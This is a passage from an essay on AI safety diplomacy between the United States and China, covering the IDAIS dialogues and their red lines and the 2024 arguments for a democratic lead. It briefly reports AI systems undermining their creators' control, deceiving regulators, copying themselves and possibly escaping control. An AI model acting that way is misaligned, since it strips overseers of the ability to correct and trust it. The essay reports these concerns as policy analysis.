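This is slow work for so many meetings, but governments need it for the more practical forms of cooperation, such as incident warnings.

Staff from American companies also met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, as the Financial Times revealed the following January. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere sent scientists and policy experts. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, but China's large technology companies did not attend. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation focused mainly on Middle East conflicts, convened the meetings with the knowledge of the White House and of British and Chinese officials. Participants discussed technical cooperation and policy ideas for the Bletchley summit. They issued no joint statement,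 so outsiders can't judge how much they agreed on. Anthropic, one of the participants, later became a prominent supporter of a democratic lead in AI.

### Five meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) want publicity as well as private discussion, so participants meet for a few days and then publish a joint statement. Four scientists founded the series: Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang was once president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

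The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, runs the meetings. Much of its known funding is American. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the forum totalling about $1.17 million, according to Good Ventures. The Packard Foundation gave $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, the second under a programme for "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". At least one funder evidently sees no conflict between promoting democracy and paying for American and Chinese scientists to meet.

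The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Nineteen people signed the statement, four of them from Chinese institutions. They wrote that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They wanted governments to register the most capable models, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They also wanted governments to define red lines and be able to shut down any system that crossed one. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

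**Beijing, March 2024.** The second meeting turned the idea of red lines into a list, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
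- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Developers would have to show that their systems stayed within these limits. The signatories also wanted a country's access to world markets to depend on an international audit of whether its rules met global standards. The signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company leaders. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, although the organisers had an incentive to report the meeting favourably.

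The third IDAIS meeting, which the Berggruen Institute helped to host, took place in Venice in September 2024. The participants' *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for three things. Countries should agree on plans for AI emergencies. Developers should have to submit a safety case, an analysis strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe, before releasing a model above a certain capability level. Governments and philanthropists should fund independent research on safety and on ways to verify what developers, and eventually other countries, say about their AI.

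Chinese institutions co-hosted the fourth meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, which dealt mainly with deception. The participants wrote that some AI systems had already shown an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them, according to IDAIS. They asked for mandatory safety testing, red lines that countries could verify, and an international body to coordinate standards. Afterwards they took the statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives.

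The fifth meeting, held in London in 2026, concentrated on attacks by non-state actors. Its participants warned that within a year, hackers with little technical skill would have some abilities that only governments had before. They asked states to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and coordinate to prevent them, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

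The requests became narrower in some respects over these meetings. At Ditchley the scientists asked for a new system of regulation within each country, while in London they concentrated on a danger both governments already feared. That may make the London statement easier to act on, but it does not address limits on the states themselves.

### How the scientists avoid the question of regimes

The Ditchley, Beijing and Venice statements do not mention democracy or authoritarian rule. They attribute the dangers to AI systems, careless developers and malicious users, without naming a country. The Ditchley statement warns that AI could disempower "existing institutions", which could mean a parliament or a ruling party. The Chinese version uses a phrase closer to "existing social mechanisms".

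The omission matters most in the Beijing red line on power. It would prohibit an AI system from gaining undue power for itself, but it would not prohibit a government from using an obedient system to watch and control its citizens, which is the central concern of the democratic framing. The red lines do not address AI surveillance in Xinjiang.

The scientists could reasonably reply that they were addressing a different danger. An agreement against self-copying AI would protect both dissidents and officials, and the Chinese scientists would probably not have signed a statement with a clause on surveillance. But the scientists didn't discuss the case for a democratic lead in their statements, so they didn't refute it.

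The scientists came closest to addressing the rivalry in Venice, where they asked states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", separate from competition over AI capabilities. In Beijing they had used the Cold War as a model, writing that scientists and governments had coordinated at its worst to help avert nuclear catastrophe. In both passages they accepted that the rivalry would continue.

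People who want democracies to lead in AI can also endorse shared red lines, at least in non-binding statements. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. By the time he signed the second, Anthropic's chief executive had publicly proposed a coalition of democracies that would secure a lead over China.

### Other statements by Chinese and Western experts

One of the best-known joint statements, and the shortest, is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It proposed no particular policy, so people with opposing views on what to do could support it. Anthropic's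 head, Dario Amodei, later called for tighter chip controls against China.

Governments at Bletchley asked for the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews the evidence on what AI can do and how it might cause harm. For the second full edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The experts, led by Bengio, controlled the content. The report does not recommend an agreement, which is partly why countries with opposed policies can support it.

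The Singapore Consensus of 2025 was instead an agreement on what researchers should study. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including scientists from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. They grouped the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes sections on the risk of losing control of AI and on secure ways to test models. Singapore was a convenient host because it has good relations with both powers and belongs to neither camp.

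The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, was more demanding. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). The signatories, who included Yao and Zhang, wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely, and "strong public buy-in". The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that the text also warned of threats to civil liberties. Chinese scientists could evidently accept such a warning when it concerned AI and not a named government.

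A month earlier, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had listed "systematic human rights violations" among the dangers of AI, alongside engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. It too named no country, but it came closer to the concern behind the democratic framing than the IDAIS statements had.

Two texts from 2026 were broader. In July the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) linked the dangers of AI to those of nuclear weapons. According to China News Service, an international meeting of scientific organisations in Beijing in October produced the Beijing Science Declaration, which called for responsible AI to help with shared global problems. General appeals like these show that many scientists want cooperation, but governments can agree with them without changing any policy.

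### Which safety research rivals can share

The Venice request to separate safety from competition assumes that this is possible. Bucknall and colleagues examined this assumption for four kinds of technical work. The first risk in the table covers both progress that everyone shares and progress that helps a rival catch up.

| Area | Advancing dangerous capabilities | Leaking sensitive information | Opportunities for harm |
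|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Small when inspectors only confirm a known claim | Visits to data centres could reveal chips and security systems | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Small when experts write down what both sides know | Small if they avoid detailed security topics | Participants could push standards that favour their own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Tools for safety research can also speed up other research | Joint systems may expose existing national ones | Someone could misuse shared computing power or insert a flaw |
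| Testing models | Methods that bring out a model's full abilities can also improve it | Serious for subjects such as cyberattacks | Small for shared test questions, larger with access to the models |

Bucknall and colleagues did not rule out cooperation even in the two harder areas, infrastructure and testing. Their best example of the difficulty with testing is the finding that language models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step". Evaluators use such techniques to find out the most a model can do, but developers can also build them into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone seeking that ability measure their progress towards it.

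The problem is smaller in verification because both sides can decide in advance what an inspector may see. The paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly over each other's territory with certified cameras of limited resolution. The AI equivalent might be a device that confirms how much computing power a training run used and reveals nothing else. But such devices are at an early stage, and developing them could require each side to disclose how its chips work.

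Protocols avoid many of these problems, but governments can use them for commercial advantage. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese firms that promoted standards favourable to themselves at a UN telecommunications agency, but consider this an exception. Some common ground already exists. A Chinese government think tank has published safety commitments signed by several leading Chinese developers, and Western companies have published their own.

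These rankings are expert judgements, and the paper does not compare the risks with the benefits of cooperation in each area. Some of its authors also want dialogue to succeed. Saad Siddiqui, one of the two lead authors, works for the Safe AI Forum, and Bengio is a co-author. But RAND researchers also contributed, and the argument is cautious enough that sceptics could accept much of it. None of the three risks depends on whether the rival is a democracy, so governments can use the paper to decide what to share without settling the dispute about political systems.

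### Whether the Chinese participants speak for themselves

Several of the Chinese participants have close ties to the state. Fu Ying was a career diplomat before she signed IDAIS statements. Two signatories of the Shanghai statement work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry think tank that published the companies' commitments. These people know what the party would dislike in a statement even if it doesn't dictate the text.

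The meetings can also serve China's wider aims. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports that Yao, speaking during the World AI Conference in July 2025, said Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for governing AI safety. At the same conference, the Chinese government proposed a new global organisation for cooperation on AI. A prestigious scientific statement signed in Shanghai helped that campaign, whether or not its signatories intended it to.

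The Chinese signatories have gone further than their government in at least one respect. Under the Beijing statement, companies could sell abroad only if their country's AI rules passed an international audit. Chinese officials seem unlikely to have scripted this demand, since they usually insist on each country's right to make its own rules.

Edelman replies to sceptics that nobody at a Track II meeting represents a government or should pretend to. The meetings are meant to develop ideas that officials lack the time to work out and can then adopt or reject. Ties to the state may even help, because one purpose of a meeting is to learn what Beijing might accept. American participants such as Kahl offer the same kind of knowledge about Washington. The arrangement becomes misleading only if one side mistakes a prepared position for a frank opinion.

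Chinese and American researchers both take risks by attending. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that opportunities for direct contact were shrinking, and that researchers should not have to fear trouble with future travel because they joined a technical discussion. She considers the main obstacles to cooperation "less technical than political". Before official talks, she wants both governments to avoid new sanctions and to moderate narratives that treat every development in AI as strategic rivalry. Xiao, an experienced participant, thus believes that both the policies and the rhetoric do damage, though she does not say which does more. As a Chinese scholar, she would probably have objected to American sanctions in any case.

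### What a signature costs

Signatories can endorse a statement without changing what they do. At Ditchley and in Beijing, they asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but no leading developer in either country is known to have done so. The Beijing statement also put the burden on developers to demonstrate that their models were safe, and senior people from Chinese companies signed it. Yet by Anthropic's count, few leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. Western companies have published more, but their leaders continued to compete hard after signing the extinction statement.

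The same people also tend to sign repeatedly. Yao, Bengio and Russell signed all five IDAIS statements. The signatories' agreement is weak evidence of what most Chinese or American researchers think, since the organisers mainly invited people who already took extreme risks seriously.

A signature can still be useful when it demands little of the signatory. In 2023 a Western official could have believed that Chinese scientists regarded loss of control as an American fantasy, but that was no longer plausible after Ditchley. Later statements supplied definitions that others could use, and the Venice participants built their proposed safety cases around the Beijing red lines.

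### Evidence of influence on governments

The best documented case of influence concerns nuclear weapons. By the spring of 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had publicly said they agreed that humans must control and take responsibility for the final decision to use these weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed nearly the same principle in Lima that November. Kahl said the participants were proud of this, and Forrest credited the glossary.

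The glossary is an unlikely explanation, because the teams had agreed on the principle months before they published it. The dialogue may well have helped, but it did not give Washington the idea, because Washington had been asking a reluctant Beijing for this promise for years. Its most plausible contribution was to let Chinese experts test the wording and tell officials in Beijing that it contained no trap. Nobody has published evidence that this happened. Historians later used Soviet files to show that the party leadership had discussed and approved such talks in 1980, but the equivalent Chinese files are closed.

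Influence on how Chinese experts discuss AI is easier to see. According to AI Safety in China, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited the *International AI Safety Report* in May 2026 to argue that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly and that managing the risks was a global problem. Xiao used the report's risk categories to propose an agenda for official talks.

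It is less clear that these ideas have reached China's leaders in the form the scientists intended. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi mentioned the danger of losing control of AI, apparently for the first time. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, he may have been worried about unpredictable systems, but an essay in the party's main theory journal a day earlier defined human control more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power. Xi also had other sources of advice. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned publicly that July about self-improving AI, as AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reported.

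Participants do not claim that unofficial talks can replace official ones. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, said that many rounds seemed to achieve nothing before a sudden advance. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the centre, argued in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that an official dialogue matters even if it starts small, because Chinese counterparts need a "green light from the top". Without that approval, Chinese experts can agree on a red line but may be unable to discuss how their country's laboratories would comply with it.

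## The case for a lead by democracies, 2024

In June 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a conference in Beijing that China should play a key role in shaping the safeguards for advanced AI, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023). In July 2024 he wrote in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarians, with "no third option."

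In 2024 Altman and others in the AI industry began to argue publicly that democracies had to stay ahead, and some of them presented a lead as the best route to an agreement with China. Altman's views may not have changed much, since he had already warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese crash programme in 2017, when he wanted government money.

### Four texts from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence would decide the military balance and that China could still compete to build it first.

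Altman's article followed in July. He called for better security against theft, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on export controls and foreign investment, and international norms for AI (Ma, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, 2024). He named the International Atomic Energy Agency and ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, as possible models for a body to set the norms (Axios, *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024).

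Government help with security and power plants would also have benefited OpenAI. Scott Bade, an analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, thought Altman wanted the government to subsidise the AI industry as a "national champion", a status other new technology industries had also sought. Altman could have had this motive and still been right about China, but it is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

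Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October, was mostly about how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. He was less hopeful about peace and freedom, because AI could help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance, and he saw no strong reason to expect the technology to favour democracies. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own supply chain, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. He took the name from a forthcoming RAND paper.

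The fourth text came from people with more experience of government. In December, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI. Philip Zelikow is a historian and former diplomat, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar heads the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their co-authors, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny, had worked together on the commission that called for tighter chip controls in 2021. The four took no position on how soon human-level AI would arrive, and wanted governments to prepare for surprises whether it was near or far off.

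### From a lead to a deal in five steps

Amodei and Aschenbrenner make broadly the same argument, which has five steps:

1. Powerful AI may give the country that has it first a decisive military advantage.
2. Authoritarian governments would use such AI to repress their own people and coerce other countries.
3. Democracies can secure a lead by restricting rivals' access to chips and protecting their own laboratories from theft.
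4. A lead gives democracies time to make their AI safe, which they would not have in a close race.
5. Rivals then join an agreement, because the coalition's terms are better than competing and losing.

Cooperation with China is the last step, so it depends on all the earlier ones. A coalition that never gained a clear lead would have no time to spare for safety and could not make China an offer from a stronger position.

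### Military advantage

Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition defeated Iraq in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and at that rate a lead of two or three years would be as large an advantage as the coalition's.

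The war shows what such a lead can do, but not that AI would produce one so quickly. Armed forces still have to buy new weapons, build them in quantity and learn to use them. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, while China has hundreds. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence by finding hidden submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and mass-producing missile interceptors.

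The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in his chapter of a RAND volume, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to the summary in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he argues that nuclear powers could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Other analysts think spies would soon erase any advantage. Nobody can settle this by experiment, and the answer depends on the limits of a technology that does not yet exist.

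Not everyone who wants democracies to lead relies on such a strong claim. Amodei wanted "robust military superiority" but thought even a temporary advantage would be useful. Zelikow and colleagues worried that any hostile state or group might find a dangerous use for AI before its victims did. That could happen without superintelligence, and preparing for it does not require winning a race.

### Repression and coercion

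There is better evidence about how an authoritarian government would use powerful AI at home. *Situational Awareness* cites China's detention of about a million Uyghurs, its suppression of political freedom in Hong Kong, and its use of phone tracking, DNA databases and facial recognition to watch its citizens. Aschenbrenner adds that past dictators always had to worry about coups and revolts, but that a dictatorship might never fall if robot soldiers and police obeyed its leader perfectly and AI systems checked every citizen for signs of disloyalty.

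There is less evidence about coercion abroad. Altman predicted that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would force foreign companies to hand over user data. Aschenbrenner admitted that he did not know the Chinese leadership's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone, but he argued that the United States should not risk its freedom on that possibility.

Part of this argument applies to any winner. Aschenbrenner wrote that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition. He preferred democracies because they can notice and correct their mistakes, and he hoped the American constitution would hold. But a constitution also depends on people who can refuse illegal orders, and he had explained how AI could replace them.

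### Chips and security

Amodei and Aschenbrenner disagreed about how to keep a lead. Amodei relied mainly on restricting China's access to advanced chips. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek had about 50,000 of them, some probably smuggled. He thought export controls could not prevent purchases of that size but could stop a company from getting a million chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. He thought Chinese chip factories would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but considered this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to come between 2026 and 2030.

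Aschenbrenner had less faith in chip controls. China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's version cost two to three times as much for the same performance, which a determined government could afford. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the entire capacity of the United States, so it might build larger data centres. He thought the real American advantage was in algorithms, and that in a few years it might be worth as much as 10 or even 100 times the computing power. But he also thought Chinese spies could easily steal the algorithms, and that American laboratories had 12 to 24 months to prevent this.

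A coalition could try both approaches, but events since 2024 have shown that either is hard to sustain. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In December 2024, Zelikow and colleagues already thought the best downloadable model might be Chinese. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment expected that Chinese models would soon match the capabilities then worrying Americans.

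Amodei responded in July 2026 by calling for tighter limits on chips and on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Supporters of controls can reasonably say that China would have come further without them. But the entente needs a lead that lasts through several American administrations, each of which will hear from chip companies that want to sell to China.

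### Time for safety

Aschenbrenner thought that developers might need to slow down just when AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. They might delay for six months to test whether they could control a system, or move much of their computing power to safety research. They could do this with a lead of two years, but he wrote that they would have no margin at all if the lead were two months.

Amodei used similar numbers, telling ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months of that lead making its AI safe and still be in front. He said this was only his best guess and "may be futile". The 2013 race model supports the basic logic, since a leader who is further ahead there can take more precautions without losing.

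A lead over China gives American companies time, but they may not use it, because the lead does not stop them from racing each other. Amodei answered that a law can bind all of them, while nobody can pass a law that binds both the United States and China. He agreed with opponents of AI legislation that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, and he hoped a larger lead would remove that objection to legislation.

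A country with a lead might not use it to be more careful. Opponents of regulation can invoke China whether the lead is two months or two years, and someone would have to decide that it was large enough to slow down for safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists already use the idea of an arms race to discard safety standards that date from the nuclear age. This criticizes how people use the framing and does not refute the claim that a lead would allow more care, but the entente works only if the leader actually takes that care.

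### The offer to rivals

Aschenbrenner called negotiating a safety treaty first "fanciful". He contrasted an AI treaty with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of weapons. Cheating on those agreements gained little, because a few extra bombs would not have changed the balance. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, a country that secretly broke an agreement could gain everything. He therefore wanted the United States to wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

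Amodei's offer was less reassuring to Beijing. His coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. It would win over more and more of the world and isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off giving up the competition. The best outcome would be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He also hoped democracies could provide information that autocracies could not block, and imagined everyone carrying an AI that could advise them on dissent.

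Americans see 1991 as the year they won the Cold War, but for the Chinese Communist Party it was the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up. A government that expected the same fate might prefer almost any risk to joining. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference deals with this problem better, though Beijing would have to trust a much stronger United States to keep it.

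Both men cited nuclear history. Amodei compared his offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that gave up military uses. Aschenbrenner called the combination of shared benefits and American strength the only approach that had ever worked. Zelikow and colleagues were more cautious, writing that Atoms for Peace had notable successes and failures.

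The history also fits China poorly. Most of the countries that accepted such terms were much weaker than the United States. The closest precedent for China is the Soviet Union, which ran its own version of Atoms for Peace and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a recognised nuclear power. It agreed to rules as a near-equal of the United States, whereas under the entente proposal, negotiations with China would begin only after it could no longer become an equal.

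China wants relief from US chip controls, but Washington refused to trade that relief for safety commitments in 2024. The United States might be more generous after winning the AI race, but Beijing has little reason to count on that.

### How the framing could help cooperation

Supporters of a democratic lead have three other arguments for the framing, which do not depend on the entente succeeding.

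**The framing reflects a real difference.** People outside a democratic government can often find out whether it is keeping its promises. Journalists can publish leaks, legislators can demand documents, and citizens can sue. This scrutiny could also restrain companies. Zelikow and colleagues write that if a government institute found that a model's dangers far outweighed its usefulness, the developer could face lawsuits large enough to bankrupt it. Chinese courts and newspapers answer to the Communist Party. A negotiator who ignored this difference might accept a Chinese promise without asking how anyone would check it.

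This is a good argument for inspections but a weaker one for waiting. The Soviet Union was also a closed society, and inspectors eventually worked there. Democracies have a weakness too, because voters can elect a new government that lets its predecessor's arrangements lapse, as happened to the Geneva channel. The difference in openness could also shrink. If the US government took control of advanced AI and classified the work, Americans would know much less about it.

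**It unites allies.** Democracies that trust each other can agree on tests and standards before they face China, which then has one set of rules to consider instead of several. Zelikow and colleagues describe how this might work in three circles. The smallest would do secret defensive work and start with the American and British safety institutes. A larger one would include the countries that make chips and other essential equipment. The widest would share scientific findings with everyone, as the *International AI Safety Report* does.

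China could not join the smallest circle, but Zelikow and colleagues would welcome it into the group of suppliers if it created its own safety institute. They compare this with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where some members are allies that also share more sensitive nuclear work with each other. This structure addresses the complaint that a coalition of democracies must shut China out, because members who can discuss secrets privately can speak more freely to outsiders about everything else.

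Still, Beijing might hesitate, because Zelikow and colleagues mention an idea for enforcing safety rules through export controls on key hardware, which mainly target China. They also want to choose members for what they can contribute, and would not automatically admit even Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States and Britain. So the coalition they describe depends on trust and technical ability at least as much as on democracy.

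**The framing gives leaders political cover.** A president with a record of criticising Beijing can sign an agreement without looking naive. The 1963 test ban and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons show that leaders can use tough language and still reach agreements, but not that the language helped. Kennedy also continued a military build-up to secure his political cover, and an AI agreement that wins support in the same way might come with more spending on military AI.

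### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), published the next month, replied to this kind of proposal. It started from the assumptions behind a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understood this, acted rationally and cared most about survival. It argued that under these assumptions a race would be a disaster for the country that started it.

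Their main argument concerns war. If China's leaders believed that an American project would soon make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have good reason to attack it first, perhaps with hackers or conventional missiles aimed at data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- China could fail to understand what was at stake, but the argument for racing assumes that it does understand.
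- The United States could hide the project, but it would need data centres too large to hide.
- China could believe that it still had a good chance of winning, which requires a close race.

The last possibility is a problem for the entente because it could mean that no size of lead is safe. Aschenbrenner wanted a comfortable lead because a close race would leave no time for safety, but Katzke and Futerman conclude that a comfortable lead would tempt the other side to attack.

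They also argue that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could defeat those of its own maker if it escaped control. It would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to catch up, and such rapid improvement would also make it hardest to control. Finally, whoever commanded a controllable superintelligence would have more power than courts, legislators or voters could check, so the United States might lose its democracy while trying to defend it.

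Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by racing while the other holds back, so neither will hold back voluntarily. In a trust dilemma, both countries most want a world in which neither races, and each would race only because it expected the other to. Reliable inspection could show each country that the other is not racing. They think inspection is feasible because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI and be separate from the wider economy.

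This last assumption is doubtful because the leading companies build advanced models to sell them, which makes a superintelligence project hard to distinguish from ordinary business. Aschenbrenner would also reply that cheating is too tempting when a few months could be decisive.

He had partly anticipated the criticism about the danger of war. He warned of strong incentives for first strikes, and wanted to offer China a deal once the United States was sure to win, partly to keep Beijing from trying sabotage or a last-minute attack. That could work if China accepted before it panicked. But China would have the most reason to strike just when American victory became certain, so the offer would have to be timed very well.

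Katzke and Futerman accept that most of *The Manhattan Trap* depends on the idea of a decisive military advantage. They distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of keeping a general lead in technology, which their argument does not rule out. Their criticism would therefore barely affect Zelikow and colleagues' coalition.

### When self-interest favours a pause

The 2026 model by Roussel and colleagues, in which two states choose between racing and pausing, is also relevant to the entente. They set the risk of catastrophe at 15%, based on surveys such as one of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. They assume that a pause removes the risk entirely. The model produces four situations, depending on how far apart the states are and how much they fear a catastrophe.

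| Situation | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Both fear a catastrophe so much that racing is not worth it |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of losing outweighs fear of catastrophe, especially when the states are nearly equal |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but will race if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the trailing state races | The leader expects to win anyway, and the trailing state sees a chance to overtake |

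In the model, nearly equal states are the most likely to race, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner feared, which gives some support to the entente. But a lead can produce subversion instead of safety. If the United States used part of its lead to be more cautious, China might take fewer precautions in order to catch up. Amodei would presumably answer that chip controls prevent China from catching up. The model can't be used to test that answer, because it assumes that the gap between the states is fixed.

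In the model, the entente's promises and threats also seem to work against each other. Amodei's offer to share the benefits should make a pause easier to sustain, but his plan for military superiority makes losing worse, which gives the trailing state more reason to race. The overall effect depends on whether Beijing believes the offer or the threat.

Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a pause, but that it is growing as more people fear losing control of AI. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe. That is weak evidence about the fears of American and Chinese leaders, who would make the decision. Two of the modellers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. That affiliation might influence their optimism about public opinion, though their mathematics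 does not depend on it.

### Three risks and a disagreement about Beijing

Rendall and colleagues published their criticism in October 2026, when people could judge the plans of 2024 against two years of experience. They assume that superintelligence is possible and may be hard to control, but not that it would certainly give its owner a decisive advantage. They argue that a race would still be dangerous because the United States might lose it, it might lead to war, and both sides might lose control of what they built.

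Rendall and colleagues are less certain about war than Katzke and Futerman. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and a nuclear power would think hard before bombing another's data centres. But leaders who merely feared a disarming attack could fire too soon in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already the most likely place for a war between the United States and China.

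Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and that Washington could then intimidate Beijing into accepting American safety rules or overthrow its government at a tolerable cost. The plan also assumes that an American government with a lead would care about safety. They point out that the Trump administration has promised global dominance in AI but shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people want.

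A defender of the entente could reply that this criticism applies to only one administration. Amodei wanted a lead for a government that would regulate its companies, and by July 2026 he was asking for both mandatory safety testing and chip controls. But a government can adopt either policy without the other, and a plan for a democratic lead has to allow for whichever leaders voters choose.

Other critics reject the plan on grounds of American interest. Tegmark argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it would damage US national security, whatever one thought of its ethics. RAND, from which Amodei took the word "entente", has since published a different approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI systems more resilient, prepare to counter new weapons, and keep its options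 open, rather than concentrate on winning or restrict the pace of progress.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that there was a race to win. They see little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Aschenbrenner did not claim in 2024 that China was already racing. He wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to the technology, which he expected it to do as AI progressed, with models beginning to do engineers' work and companies spending trillions of dollars. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race will be what alerts the Party.

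This disagreement matters more for the framing than the one about military power. If Chinese leaders respond mainly to what AI can do, milder American language will not keep them out of a race, and the case for building a lead in advance is stronger. If they respond to what Americans say they intend to do with AI, an essay that looks forward to an eternal 1991 could help make China the rival that its strategy is meant to defeat.

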